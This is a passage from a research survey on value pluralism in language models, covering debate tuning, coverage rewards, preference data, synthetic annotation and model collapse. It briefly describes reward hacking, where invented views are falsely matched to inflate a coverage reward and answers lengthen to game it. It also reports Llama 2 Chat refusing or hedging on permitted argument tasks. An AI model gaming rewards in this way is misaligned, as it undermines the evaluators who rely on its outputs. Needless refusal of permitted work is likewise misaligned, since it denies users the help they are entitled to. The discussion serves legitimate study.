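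| Model | Asked to support | Asked to oppose | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat | 19.6% | 42.9% | 31.3% |
| Vicuna | 90.0% | 79.6% | 84.8% |
| Tuned on statements written without debate | 94.6% | 81.3% | 87.9% |
| Tuned on statements from one round of debate | 95.4% | 95.0% | 95.2% |
| Tuned on statements from two rounds of debate | 95.8% | 97.9% | 96.9% |

Llama 2 Chat did badly because it tended to refuse or take a safe middle position. Debate improved almost only the responses that opposed a topic, where the other models were weaker. Some of that gain may come from revision rather than debate, since the comparison did not include a single model criticising and rewriting its own draft.

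Human checkers also reviewed 100 answers each from Vicuna and the DebaTune model. They found material for the wrong side in 53 of Vicuna's answers and 11 of DebaTune's. The researchers had deliberately included every answer that GPT-4 failed, so these figures are not overall error rates. GPT-4's scores imply about 73 and 15 failures among the 480 test answers, so the human checkers found the same large difference but were a little more lenient.

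The user supplies the argument in this test, so it measures how well a model follows instructions and does not reward a wider range of arguments. Training on five arguments per side gave an average pass rate of 93.3%, the same as training on one. An older model, Alpaca, reached 91.0% mainly by repeating the argument in the request and adding little. DebaTune shows that a few thousand generated statements can make a model argue either side reliably, but all the arguments came from GPT-3.5. Li and colleagues thought human-written statements would be a better source.

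### Rewarding a model for covering views

Fu, Son and Bogunovic trained models to present several views even when the user doesn't ask for more than one (*Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, 2026). They used reinforcement learning, in which a model writes several answers to a question, a program scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely.

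The model first learned a fixed answer format through instruction tuning. Each answer begins with a list of views, such as "In the perspective of property rights, ...", and ends with a readable summary. The scoring program needs the list because it compares each item with a set of reference views for that question.

The comparison uses embeddings from a small model that Fu and colleagues had trained to tell different views apart. The program masks words that appear in the question, since every view is likely to repeat them. It then finds the most similar pair of a generated view and a reference view, records it as a match and removes both. It repeats this until all remaining pairs have a similarity below 0.70.

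Removing matched views prevents the model from earning credit for the same reference twice, but it can create false matches. Suppose that two generated views both say that hard work leads to burnout, and that the references are burnout and lost family time. The first generated view matches "burnout". If the second has a similarity of 0.72 to "lost family time", the program will count that as a match too. (This example is invented. In the researchers' own test, the matching was about 94% accurate.)

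The reward for an answer is roughly

*R* = 1.5 × coverage + 0.3 × uniqueness + format.

Coverage is the share of reference views with a match. Uniqueness is the number of distinct views in the answer, after the program groups near-duplicates, divided by the number listed. The format term is worth up to 0.2. (The program awards the first two terms in steps, which the formula leaves out.)

Accurate matching makes a large difference. On questions with five reference views, a 3-billion-parameter model scored 54.6 after training with the full method. It scored 39.4 when each generated view was simply matched to its nearest reference, and 30.1 when the researchers also used the embedding model without its special training.

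### Ten views, six matches

The reward includes no penalty for views that match nothing. Validity, the share of the model's views that people support, would expose them.

Suppose people hold eight views on whether it is good to be a hard worker. A model lists ten, and six of them match. Its coverage is 6/8, or 0.75, and its validity is 6/10, or 0.6. The table compares this answer with three variations, using the formula for the reward without the format term and assuming that all the listed views are distinct:

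| Answer | Views listed | Matches | Coverage | Validity | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 6 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 1.43 |
| Without the four unsupported views | 6 | 6 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.43 |
| With ten invented views added | 20 | 6 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 1.43 |
| With ten invented views, one falsely matched | 20 | 7 | 0.88 | 0.35 | 1.61 |

Adding ten invented views doubles the length of the list, which would look like a large improvement to anyone who only counted distinct views. Coverage and the reward don't change, so the problem shows up only in validity. If the program mistakes one invented view for a real one, coverage and the reward both rise. Each extra view adds another chance of such a mistake and doesn't lower the reward unless it is a duplicate.

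Fu and colleagues saw a milder form of this during training. Without the uniqueness term, answers kept getting longer, which they interpret as an attempt to inflate coverage. Adding the term stabilized the length. This suggests the answers did not fill up with invented views, but the main results include no measure of validity to confirm this.

### Results against a modular system

The main competing method was modular pluralism, in which several models, each trained on text with a different outlook, comment on the question and another model merges their comments. Fu and colleagues used six commenting models with 7 billion parameters each and a merging model with 14 billion.

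They ran two tests of coverage. The first used held-out questions from their own dataset and measured how strongly each answer implied the reference views, on a scale to 100. The second, an adapted version of OP-Bench, used views from real people, with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge and a scale to 1:

| Model | Own dataset | OP-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B, asked for several views | 27.2 | 0.326 |
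| Qwen2.5 3B, after training | 46.7 | 0.359 |
| Qwen3 8B, asked for several views | 27.3 | 0.337 |
| Qwen3 8B, after training | 47.2 | 0.428 |
| Modular system | 39.2 | 0.389 |
| GPT-5.4, asked for several views | 39.2 | 0.441 |

The trained 3-billion-parameter model beat the modular system by 19% on the paper's own dataset but did worse than it on OP-Bench. The 8-billion-parameter model beat the modular system on both. GPT-5.4, with no special training, did best on OP-Bench.

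The first test favours the trained models because their training included thousands of questions with reference views of the same kind. Training raised the smaller model's score by 72% on that test but by only 10% on OP-Bench. For the larger model, the gains were 73% and 27%. The method therefore also improves performance on other questions, but by much less than the first test suggests.

### Who supplied the reference views?

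Models wrote what Fu and colleagues call "human reference perspectives". These come from ValuePrism, a dataset in which an OpenAI model listed values, rights and duties relevant to everyday situations and people assessed the list. Fu and colleagues removed redundant views from 16,123 of the 31,028 situations. They then had Qwen3 14B write more views for 3,284 situations that had only three or four left, and people reviewed and edited the additions.

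High coverage on this dataset means that a model can reproduce a list of views that other models wrote and people approved. Reviewers can delete a view that nobody would defend, but they are less likely to notice a missing one. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the data may favour the values of majority groups.

Reference views can also come from published documents. In *DEBATEQA*, Xu, Qi and colleagues (2026) retrieved documents on 2,941 debatable questions from websites they considered trustworthy, such as those of universities and governments. GPT-4 extracted and expanded the points of view, and three annotators checked that the documents supported them. Each view therefore has a source outside the model, but the views reflect what institutions publish more than what people think. The tested models were generally good at recognising that a question was debatable but varied considerably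 in how many of the views they covered.

The published example from that dataset, on whether birth order influences personality, also shows how hard it is to count views. One of its three views is that birth order has no meaningful effect on broad personality traits, and another is that it has no effect on four named traits. Counting these separately gives extra weight to one side of the debate.

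*PERSPECTRA* (Nie, Omoomi and colleagues, 2026) starts with 762 arguments that people posted on Kialo, a debating website. GPT-4o expanded each argument into five versions in the style of Reddit comments, so the views came from people, though a model wrote the final text. When asked to count the distinct opinions in a paragraph that mixed several of these texts, models tended to count too many. An automated judge scoring how well an answer covers different views could make the same mistake and credit a model for rewording one opinion.

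Users of a debating website are not a cross-section of the public. Wu and Bodhwani stress that what counts as coverage depends on who proposes and approves the views. Of the 29 works that met their strictest criteria, four were on Overton pluralism, and none of those four tested coverage for a particular country or subgroup. A model could therefore cover all eight views in a general reference set and still omit one that is common among, say, older people in India.

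### When both candidates are the same

Preference tuning often makes a model's answers more alike, but preference data could instead teach a model that people's tastes differ. This works only if the answers people choose between differ in the ways their tastes do.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, give the example of a user who writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want an answer that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. Suppose religious users score a spiritual answer two points higher than a secular one, and secular users do the reverse. Under the standard formula for preferences, religious users would pick the spiritual answer 88% of the time and secular users 12% of the time.

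Now suppose that both candidates are secular and almost identical. Each group scores them equally and picks each one half the time. The two groups have opposite tastes but produce the same data, so no training method could tell the groups apart. More choices or more varied annotators would not help.

To test whether this happens in practice, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants saw everyday requests, such as one for travel recommendations, and chose among four answers. Three expressed different values, and the fourth was an ordinary answer from Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers used two dimensions from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, to secular-rational values. The other runs from survival values, such as economic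 and physical security, to self-expression.

People's choices varied widely within every country, but in English, 21 models almost always gave secular-rational and self-expressive answers. Only 41% of the participants' preference scores fell within the range of those answers. The main analysis excludes cases where participants chose the ordinary Llama answer, which they did 61% of the time in the United States and 35% in India. When the researchers included those cases, preferences shifted towards self-expression, but a substantial minority in each country still favoured survival values.

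### Candidates that differ on purpose

Zhang and colleagues propose negatively correlated sampling, in which including one kind of answer among the candidates makes another of the same kind less likely. They did this by asking one model for four responses "that represent diverse values". They compare their prompt with the one Hayati and colleagues used to extract opinions on a statement, but they applied theirs to ordinary chatbot requests.

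When four answers were sampled independently, at least one was traditional 15% of the time and at least one was survival-oriented 30% of the time. The new prompt raised these figures to 60% and 53% without naming any of the values.

The researchers then tested whether a model could learn a preference from such candidates. They took questions from PRISM, the dataset about contested values, and made three sets of candidate answers. GPT-4o chose the candidate that best expressed a given value, and models learned from its choices. The table shows how often GPT-4o then found that the trained model expressed the value better than the original model did, where 50% means no change. The results are for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model after instruction tuning and direct preference optimization:

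| Value | One model, independent answers | 21 models, independent answers | One model, deliberately different answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 48.9% | 56.3% | 81.2% |
| Secular-rational | 52.8% | 52.7% | 70.1% |
| Survival | 50.9% | 61.6% | 80.8% |
| Self-expression | 67.6% | 63.2% | 95.8% |

Asking one model for different answers worked much better than mixing answers from 21 models. It even helped with values that models already tend to express, because a preference for them is easier to learn when some of the candidate answers lack them. But when the same model received ten preferred answers as examples in its prompt instead of being fine-tuned, it scored lower on survival values with the deliberately different candidates (42.8%) than with those from the 21 models (49.4%).

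GPT-4o both chose the preferred answers and judged the results, so the experiment shows that a model can be trained to give answers that GPT-4o rates as traditional. The experiment did not test whether people with traditional values would prefer those answers. On 120 comparisons that the researchers labelled by hand, GPT-4o was 85.8% accurate on the traditional dimension and 78.3% accurate on the survival dimension.

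### The Community Alignment dataset

Zhang and colleagues used the same sampling method to collect choices from people. Their dataset, Community Alignment, first appeared in 2025 and contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the same five countries. About two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. For the first request in each conversation, annotators chose among three deliberately different answers and one ordinary answer, all from Llama 3.3 70B. For later requests, all four answers were deliberately different.

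Annotators were instructed to follow their own opinions and ignore what the company might want, which is descriptive annotation in the sense of Röttger and colleagues. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 requests, so readers can see how opinion divides on a single set of answers, whereas PRISM has one annotator per request. Annotators also explained their choices in 44% of the comparisons, and half of the annotators completed at least 26 conversations, enough to study an individual's tastes.

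The dataset has gaps that matter for contested questions. Llama wrote the requests shared among many annotators and was instructed to avoid politics, hate speech and human rights, among other subjects, so these requests probably include few of the most divisive issues. Annotators could raise such subjects themselves, but usually only one person would judge the answers. All annotators also needed some English, even to work in Hindi or Portuguese.

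The larger limit is that one model, Llama, wrote all the candidates. As Wu and Bodhwani point out, people can't choose a viewpoint that isn't among the options. Even with the improved prompt, 40% of the candidate sets in the earlier test had no traditional answer. Human choices can show which of Llama's answers people prefer and how those preferences differ, but they can't measure support for views missing from those answers.

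### Twenty-five ratings for each answer

Language models often learn from preference data through a reward model, which may handle divided opinion poorly. Jiang and colleagues collected human ratings of answers to 50 open-ended requests from their Infinity-Chat collection. For each request, 25 people rated each of 15 answers from 1 to 5, and 25 people compared each of ten pairs of answers, for a total of 18,750 ratings and 12,500 comparisons. People often disagreed, and for some pairs their votes were split almost evenly among all the options.

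Jiang and colleagues then compared the average human ratings with scores from six reward models, four language models acting as judges, and 56 language models whose scores reflected the probability they assigned to each answer. In all three groups, the scores tracked human ratings less closely when annotators disagreed strongly or when the answers were of similar quality. A reward model may therefore give clearly different scores to two answers that people like equally on average, and preference tuning would then favour the higher-scoring one.

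Part of this drop would occur even with a very good reward model. If 25 ratings are spread evenly from 1 to 5, their average is 3, so the most disputed answers all have averages near the middle of the scale. Correlations usually fall when the values being predicted barely vary. The groups of most disputed answers were also small, containing 15 to 120 of the 750 rated answers.

The comparison also uses only the average rating, which hides how raters disagree. Each answer has 25 ratings, so researchers could instead test whether a model predicts how those ratings are distributed.

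## Can generated labels replace human labels in subjective tasks?

A developer with 10,000 unlabelled comments might want labels to train a classifier, which will then label future comments by itself. Or the developer might want to estimate what people think, for example what share of the comments people over 50 find offensive. A model can supply labels cheaply for either purpose, but a consistent bias in those labels will distort the result. A small sample of human labels can correct an estimate, but it can't correct the thousands of individual labels that a classifier learns from.

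### Training on the split

A classifier for a subjective task can learn from annotators' disagreement as well as from their majority view. It does this by minimising the soft-label loss,

−Σᵢ Σ꜀ *p*ᵢ(*c*) log *q*ᵢ(*c*),

where *p*ᵢ(*c*) is the share of annotators who gave text *i* the label *c*, and *q*ᵢ(*c*) is the probability that the classifier gives that label. This is the cross-entropy used in instruction tuning, so it is lowest when the classifier's probabilities match the annotators' split.

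Muscato, Bushipaka and colleagues (2025), in *Embracing Diversity*, compared the two kinds of training on news articles about 57 controversial topics. Three crowdworkers had labelled each article as for, against, neutral or not about the topic. The researchers also had three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters label the articles, and treated each model as another annotator. They then trained two small language models, BERT and RoBERTa, as classifiers on each set of labels.

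The table gives accuracy and F1. For each label, F1 combines precision (how often the classifier is right when it uses the label) with recall (how many of the texts with that label it finds). The figures are averages over the four labels:

| Classifier | Training labels | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Human, majority | 36.7% | 33.8 |
| BERT | Human, soft | 46.8% | 46.8 |
| RoBERTa | Human, majority | 56.1% | 57.2 |
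| RoBERTa | Human, soft | 60.4% | 61.9 |
| RoBERTa | Model, majority | 61.8% | 19.1 |
| RoBERTa | Model, soft | 61.8% | 19.1 |

Human soft labels helped both classifiers. But the test set had only 139 articles, so RoBERTa's gain in accuracy amounts to six more correct answers. The evaluation also scored both versions against the majority label, so the scores don't show whether the predicted splits resembled the real ones. The researchers had removed every article without a majority label, excluding the most divisive cases.

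Some of the gain may come from softening the labels rather than from disagreement between annotators. In the printed example, two votes for "pro" (in favour) and one for "neutral" become 0.6 and 0.2 instead of two thirds and one third, and the two labels that nobody chose get 0.1 each. These figures fit a softmax, a function that turns scores into probabilities, applied to the vote counts, which would give a unanimous choice a probability of 87%. Softening labels can help a classifier even when annotators agree, and a comparison with softened majority labels would have shown how much it contributed.

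The classifiers trained on model labels had the highest accuracy in the table and by far the lowest F1, because they labelled every article "pro". That was correct for 63 of the 102 test articles, giving an accuracy of 61.8% and an average F1 of 19.1. All three labelling models had used "pro" heavily (Mistral did so for 69% of articles), so a classifier could easily score well by always answering "pro".

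Muscato and colleagues conclude that people provide better labels than models, but their experiment doesn't establish this because it tested each classifier only on labels from the source it was trained on. The classifiers trained on model labels failed to predict other model labels, and the researchers never tested them on human labels. The experiment does show that imbalanced labels can make training fail and that accuracy alone can hide the failure.

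### Texts written to order

A model can label real articles, but a developer can also choose the label first and have the model write a text to fit it, such as a sarcastic headline. In *Synthetic Data Generation with Large Language Models for Text Classification*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2023) used GPT-3.5 this way for ten tasks. For each label they generated 3,000 texts, either from instructions alone or with a few real texts as examples. They then trained classifiers on the generated texts and tested them on real ones.

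To rank the tasks by subjectivity, they asked 54 crowdworkers which of two tasks was more objective, ten times each. Other crowdworkers labelled a sample of texts from every task. The table shows six of the tasks, from least to most subjective according to the ranking, though some are tied. Agreement is Krippendorff's alpha, and the other columns are F1 scores for BERT:

| Task | Human agreement | Real texts | Generated, no examples | Generated, with examples |
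|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topic | 0.51 | 95.3 | 89.3 | 91.5 |
| Film review, positive or negative | 0.19 | 87.6 | 81.2 | 81.1 |
| Spam | 0.27 | 97.2 | 93.8 | 94.3 |
| Irony in tweets | 0.03 | 72.2 | 63.4 | 81.5 |
| Sarcasm in headlines | 0.01 | 89.9 | 51.1 | 63.6 |
| Humour | 0.06 | 97.0 | 56.0 | 86.9 |

Classifiers trained on texts generated without real examples scored 3 to 6 points lower than those trained on real texts on the four most objective tasks, and an average of 27 points lower on the six most subjective. Giving the language model real examples recovered much of the loss. On irony, the resulting classifier outperformed the one trained on real tweets, which Li and colleagues tentatively attribute to the creativity of language models.

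They also found that the generated texts were less varied than real ones. By one measure, the average distance from each text to its nearest neighbour, the shortfall was significantly larger for the subjective tasks. This supports the suspicion that generated data is narrowest where people's language and judgements vary most.

However, a classifier trained on real data matched the official humour and sarcasm labels 90% to 97% of the time, even though crowdworkers agreed about these texts hardly more than chance. The official labels must therefore follow a pattern that the crowdworkers' judgements did not. For instance, the headlines came from selected outlets, so a classifier could do well by recognising an outlet's style. GPT-3.5 could not reproduce such a cue from instructions alone, but it could learn it from examples. Part of the 27-point loss may therefore reflect quirks of the datasets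 rather than subjectivity.

A second test was done within each task, instead of comparing different tasks. On eight of the ten tasks, classifiers trained on generated texts became more accurate when the researchers kept only test items on which annotators agreed. Classifiers trained on real texts showed the same trend, but it was usually weaker. This is better evidence that generated data, at least from a 2023 model, is particularly weak for items that annotators disagree about.

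### Where model labels have worked

More favourable results come mostly from tasks with one intended answer. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which Horych and colleagues had three language models label text for media bias and kept the majority vote. Classifiers trained on the resulting 48,330 labels performed about as well as those trained on expert labels, and sometimes better. They also scored 5% to 9% higher than the language models that had supplied the labels. A classifier can outperform the models that labelled its training data because scattered mistakes in a large training set partly cancel out.

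The same survey reports that some instruction-tuned models, such as Flan-T5, label too little content as abusive, while models with preference tuning, such as Llama 2 Chat, label too much. Both tendencies held across several datasets and prompts. A majority vote among models that share a tendency would preserve it, and so would a classifier trained on the resulting labels.

Annotators can disagree even when a task has a right answer. Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs*, had 24 language students mark whether sentences in TED talks express an emotion, judge someone's behaviour or evaluate a thing. The students agreed poorly with one another, while the language models came closest to a trained linguist's labels. After fine-tuning, a model reached an F1 of 0.77. The researchers call the task highly subjective, but it is prescriptive annotation,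 because the annotators had to apply categories from a linguistic theory. Much of the disagreement probably reflects inexperience. Model labels could plausibly replace the students' labels here, but they would be harder to justify if the aim were to learn how different readers respond to the sentences.

### Personas as extra annotators

Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test of generated labels as training data for descriptive tasks in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*. Their program predicts the rating a particular person will give a text. It contains several small networks, called experts, and a gate that picks two or three of them based on the text, the annotator and the annotator's demographic group. The program then combines the outputs of the chosen experts into one predicted rating.

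Such a program needs ratings from many kinds of people, but most datasets have few from smaller groups. The researchers tried to fill the gaps with persona prompting, in which they gave four models a demographic description and asked for a short explanation followed by a rating.

They compared the models with two simple baselines, one that picks ratings at random and one that always gives the dataset's average rating. The table shows how far the predictions were from the human ratings on average. The scale has three points for safety, which concerns whether a chatbot's reply is harmful, and five points for the rest:

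| Material | Human ratings per item | Random | Always the average | Llama 3.3 70B personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness of Reddit comments | 8.7 | 0.954 | 0.815 | 0.778 |
| Safety of chatbot replies | 123 | 0.851 | 0.829 | 0.488 |
| Toxicity of social media comments | 4.7 | 1.311 | 1.045 | 0.927 |
| Politeness of emails | 6.7 | 1.127 | 0.846 | 0.933 |
| Doctors' communication with patients | 3.3 | 1.233 | 0.873 | 1.015 |

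Llama's personas beat the average on three datasets but did worse than it on politeness and doctor–patient conversations. The other three models beat the average in only one of 15 comparisons. Xu and colleagues describe the match with human ratings as moderate, which is fair for Llama but overstates the match for the other models.

Even the large gain on safety is partly an effect of the baseline. Suppose three quarters of annotators rate a reply 1 (safe) and a quarter rate it 3 (harmful). The average is 1.5, and guessing it every time gives an average error of 0.75. Always guessing 1 gives an error of 0.5. On a scale where most people choose one end or the other, the average is a poor guess, so beating it takes little understanding of the annotators. (The figures are invented.)

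The prompts may also have affected the results. For the doctor–patient conversations, the prompt included an instruction to aim for ratings across the whole scale. That instruction would add errors if people's ratings cluster together, and it creates variety unrelated to the persona.

### Adding and weighting the persona ratings

Xu and colleagues then added Llama's persona ratings to the human training data. They varied how many they added and which personas supplied them:

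- half as many persona ratings as human ratings for each item, from random personas
- as many persona ratings as human ratings, from random personas
- enough ratings from random personas to bring every item up to the highest number that any item had
- ratings from a curated set of personas, half of them typical of a cluster of similar annotators and half from the clusters most unlike it

They combined each of these with three ways of training. In one, the program trained on persona ratings first and human ratings afterwards. In another, it trained on both together and counted every rating equally. The third also mixed them, but gave each persona rating a weight of

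*w* = 1 / (*E*group · *E*cluster · *P*),

while human ratings had a weight of 1. *E*group is the model's average error for the persona's demographic groups, *E*cluster is its error for a cluster of people with a similar combination of characteristics, and *P* is how common that cluster is. The formula favours personas that the model imitates well and people whom the dataset under-represents. With equal errors, a persona from a cluster containing 5% of annotators counts four times as much as one from a cluster containing 20%. One drawback is that the rarest clusters also have the fewest human ratings from which to estimate the errors.

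The gains were mainly in offensiveness and safety, where mixing human and persona ratings helped with or without weights. Random personas helped more than curated ones, which surprised the researchers. Half the curated personas came from clusters chosen for their unusual views, so the curated ratings probably exaggerated how often people disagree.

Persona ratings brought no clear benefit overall on politeness, although the weighted, curated version had the lowest error of all. They brought no benefit on the doctor–patient conversations, where the curated personas did worst. Annotators of these conversations had to imagine being a man with prostate cancer and judge how the doctor treated him. Xu and colleagues suggest that such judgements depend on a person's own experience of healthcare, which a list of demographic characteristics doesn't reveal.

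The paper explains the differences between datasets mainly by how much annotators disagree, but a simpler explanation fits equally well. Adding persona ratings helped on the two datasets where those ratings were more accurate than the average, and did little or nothing on the two where they were less accurate. There are too few datasets to tell which explanation is right. Either way, the method failed where developers would most want it, which is where human ratings are scarce. It did not help on the doctor–patient conversations, which had the fewest human ratings per item, but it helped a good deal on the safety data, which had 123 ratings for every item.

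Human ratings improved results more reliably. In a separate test, fine-tuning a smaller Llama model on them cut its average error across gender groups from 0.85 to 0.71 for offensiveness and from 0.79 to 0.59 for politeness. Xu and colleagues recommend using synthetic ratings sparingly in personal domains, labelling them clearly, and never substituting them for human judgements.

### Correcting an average with a small human sample

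When the aim is to estimate what people think, the developer doesn't need every label to be right. It is enough to know how far off the labels are on average. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, measures this with a random sample of human labels. The corrected estimate is

*M*(all) + [*H*(sample) − *M*(sample)],

where *M* is the average of the model's labels and *H* the average of the human ones.

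Suppose a model labels 10,000 comments and marks 30% of them as offensive. People then label a random 200 of these comments without seeing the model's labels. They mark 80 (40%) as offensive, while the model marked 56 of the same 200 (28%). The human rate is 12 points higher, so the corrected estimate for all 10,000 comments is 30% + 12 points, or 42%.

The developer could also have ignored the model and reported the 40% from the human sample. That estimate would be unbiased too, but less precise. The model found fewer offensive comments in the sample than in the full set (28% against 30%), which suggests that the sample was slightly milder than the rest, and the correction allows for this. If 30 of the 200 comments were offensive only to the people and six only to the model, the 95% confidence interval would be about ±5.7 points, compared with ±6.8 points for the human labels alone. Matching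 that precision without the model would take about 280 human labels, so the model's 10,000 labels are worth roughly 80 human ones. (The numbers are again invented.)

A model whose labels had little to do with people's judgements would make the estimate less precise. A refined version therefore multiplies the model's contribution by a number λ:

*H*(sample) + λ · [*M*(all) − *M*(sample)].

This gives the same 42% as before when λ is 1, and 40% when λ is 0, which leaves the model out. The program chooses the λ that minimises the uncertainty, so in large samples using a poor model wastes little beyond the cost of running it.

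The correction applies only to the average. It doesn't identify which of the 7,000 comments the model called harmless are ones people would object to, so it can't improve the model's labels as training data. The 42% also reflects only the judgments of the kinds of people who labelled the sample.

### Estimates for separate groups

*Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić, 2026) extends the correction to groups that judge differently. Its method, Perspective-Driven Inference, estimates a separate average for each group and collects more human ratings from the groups whose ratings the model predicts worst.

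In their main test, they had 1,000 human ratings of Reddit comments and another 1,000 of emails, from the same sources as Xu and colleagues' offensiveness and politeness data. They hid these ratings and let the method reveal only 200 per task. It proceeds in four steps:

1. It reveals 100 ratings at random.
2. A small program learns from them to predict the model's squared error from the annotator's demographic characteristics.
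3. The method reveals the other 100 ratings in three batches, favouring annotators with a high predicted error, and updates the predictions after each batch.
4. It computes the corrected average for each group, weighting each revealed rating by one divided by its chance of selection.

The weights in the last step prevent the uneven selection from distorting the averages. A rating with a 20% chance of selection counts twice as much as one with a 40% chance, because it stands in for twice as many hidden ratings.

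Mehrotra and colleagues repeated the procedure 20 times. They checked how often the 95% confidence interval contained the average of all the human ratings for an age group, and how far the estimate was from that average. These are the results for offensiveness, with model labels from GPT-5.2 and errors in percentage points:

| Method | Intervals containing the human average | Average error, three age groups | Error, 50 and over |
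|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 alone, instructions only | 11.7% | 20.11 | 27.90 |
| GPT-5.2 alone, with examples | 53.3% | 14.21 | 24.54 |
| GPT-5.2 alone, personas | 13.3% | 19.68 | 28.40 |
| Corrected, random sample | 95.0% | 3.86 | 5.64 |
| Corrected, Perspective-Driven Inference | 95.0% | 6.04 | 5.24 |

An interval based on model labels alone should contain the human average 95% of the time, but it did so only 12% to 53% of the time. Collecting more model labels makes this worse, because the interval shrinks around the wrong value. With either form of correction, 200 human ratings were enough to fix the problem.

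Most of the benefit came from the correction, and very little came from choosing whom to ask. Perspective-Driven Inference collected about 26 ratings from people aged 50 and over, compared with 22 under random sampling, and reduced the error for that group by 0.4 points. But the error for people under 35 rose from 2.38 to 7.31 points, and random sampling had the lower average error. The researchers therefore present their method as a way to improve estimates for the groups that models represent worst, not as a better method overall.

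The emails showed a similar trade-off, but model labels were much less misleading there. The intervals from GPT-5.2 alone contained the human average 88% to 93% of the time, and its average error was only about a point higher than that of a random human sample. For people aged 50 and over, Perspective-Driven Inference had an error of 11.2 points, compared with 13.6 for random sampling. This gain is more useful, but the error is still large because the method had only about 12 ratings from this group.

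Mehrotra and colleagues also tested eight models with three prompts each, and found that the labels needed correction whichever model produced them. At best, the intervals contained the human average for 73% of demographic groups. The median share was 45% for politeness and 9% for offensiveness. Including a few human examples in the prompt usually helped. For Claude Haiku 4.5, it cut the error on offensiveness from 28.9 to 5.3 points, while asking the model to adopt personas raised the error to 48.4. A developer would need human ratings to tell which prompt was more accurate.

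Collecting more human ratings from particular groups can help only if the model's errors differ between groups. Mehrotra and colleagues checked this on three more datasets. For irony and for hate speech about Brexit, the error rates were about the same for every group, so they didn't run the method. For sarcasm, the model was wrong about 38% of Black annotators' labels and 23% to 30% of other groups' labels. The method collected 38% more ratings from Black annotators than random sampling did, but reduced the error for them only from 8.67 to 8.21 points. The average error over all ethnic groups was again higher. They suggest using the initial random ratings to check for differences between groups before deciding how to spend the rest of the budget.

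A group's average also doesn't show how its members disagree, as in the earlier example of the Reddit comment. A developer could estimate the group's overall split across a set of texts by applying the same correction to the share of people choosing each point on the scale. Finding the split for each text would still require several people to rate it.

### When annotators see the model's labels first

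A compromise that looks cheaper is to have the model label everything and ask people to review its suggestions. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested this in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* with 410 crowdworkers, who supplied over 7,000 annotations. The main material was 200 excerpts from community conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination. The crowdworkers chose from 20 labels, such as "family and friends" or "basing decisions on data", and could apply several to one excerpt.

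Five people labelled each excerpt without help. Other groups of five saw GPT-4's suggestions, either as a list, as a list that named AI as the source, or as labels already highlighted on the screen. A label counted if at least three of the five chose it:

| Measure | No suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's labels that the majority also chose | 40% | 81–87% |
| GPT-4's labels that all five people chose | 8% | 28–38% |
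| GPT-4's F1 against the human labels | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Excerpts labelled "basing decisions on data" | 4 | 19 |
| Average time per excerpt | 54 seconds | 66–79 seconds |

(The figures for F1 and for the 19 excerpts come from the group that saw a plain list.)

The suggestions roughly doubled annotators' agreement with GPT-4. Annotators found them about as helpful whether or not they were told that the suggestions came from AI. The suggestions would also have changed the conclusion of a researcher studying why people got vaccinated, because "basing decisions on data" went from the rarest internal motive to joint second. Annotators became more confident but no faster, perhaps partly because they had to answer an additional question about whether the suggestions were helpful.

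The change may not be a mistake, since people choosing among 20 labels may overlook some that apply, and a suggestion could remind them. The experiment had no independent standard for the right labels, so it can't distinguish reminders from undue influence. Schroeder and colleagues found no significant change in how often annotators failed simple comprehension checks, so they had not stopped reading.

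In a subjective task, showing annotators the same suggested labels is a problem even if every suggestion is reasonable, because their judgments are no longer independent. Five people who start from the same list will agree more than five who start from nothing, so their soft labels will understate how much people differ. Researchers often treat high agreement as a sign of reliable data, but here it would partly reflect how much the suggestions influenced the annotators.

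Testing a model against labels that people made after seeing its suggestions also overstates its performance. GPT-4's F1 was 0.47 against labels from people who had worked unaided, but 0.79 when annotators had seen its suggestions. Llama 3.1 70B showed almost the same increase when annotators had seen its own suggestions. Using a second model as the check would not solve this, because the two models' labels matched each other with an F1 of 0.62, higher than either model achieved against unaided annotators.

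The same influence would undermine a correction based on human labels. If the people checking the 200 comments had seen the model's answers, the 12-point gap might have shrunk to four, giving an estimate of 34% instead of 42%. The confidence interval would probably have narrowed too, because people would have disagreed with the model about fewer comments. Crowdworkers who secretly consult a model could have a similar effect. The human sample therefore has to come from people working without suggestions, even if the developer uses assisted labelling for the rest of the data.

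## What happens when models are trained on other models' uniform output?

A model trained on generated opinions may then write the training data for another model. Repeating this many times can cause model collapse, which begins with the loss of rare content. Collapse can start even when every model reproduces its training data perfectly, because each new dataset is only a sample.

Suppose 2% of people object to hard work because it puts pressure on their colleagues. A model learns that proportion exactly, and a developer samples 100 opinions from the model. The probability that none of them contains this objection is 0.98^100, or about 13%. In that case, a model trained only on those 100 opinions would give the objection a probability of zero, and no later model in the chain could recover it. If the objection does appear, its share might now be 1% or 4%, and the next round samples from that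 new share. After five rounds the objection has disappeared in just over half of such chains, and after ten in about 70%.

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., 2024) proves that a chain like this always ends with a single view, and that each view's chance of being the one that remains equals its original share. The arithmetic describes a model that learns only from its latest dataset. A real language model also draws on its pretraining, so it may produce an objection that its tuning data lacked.

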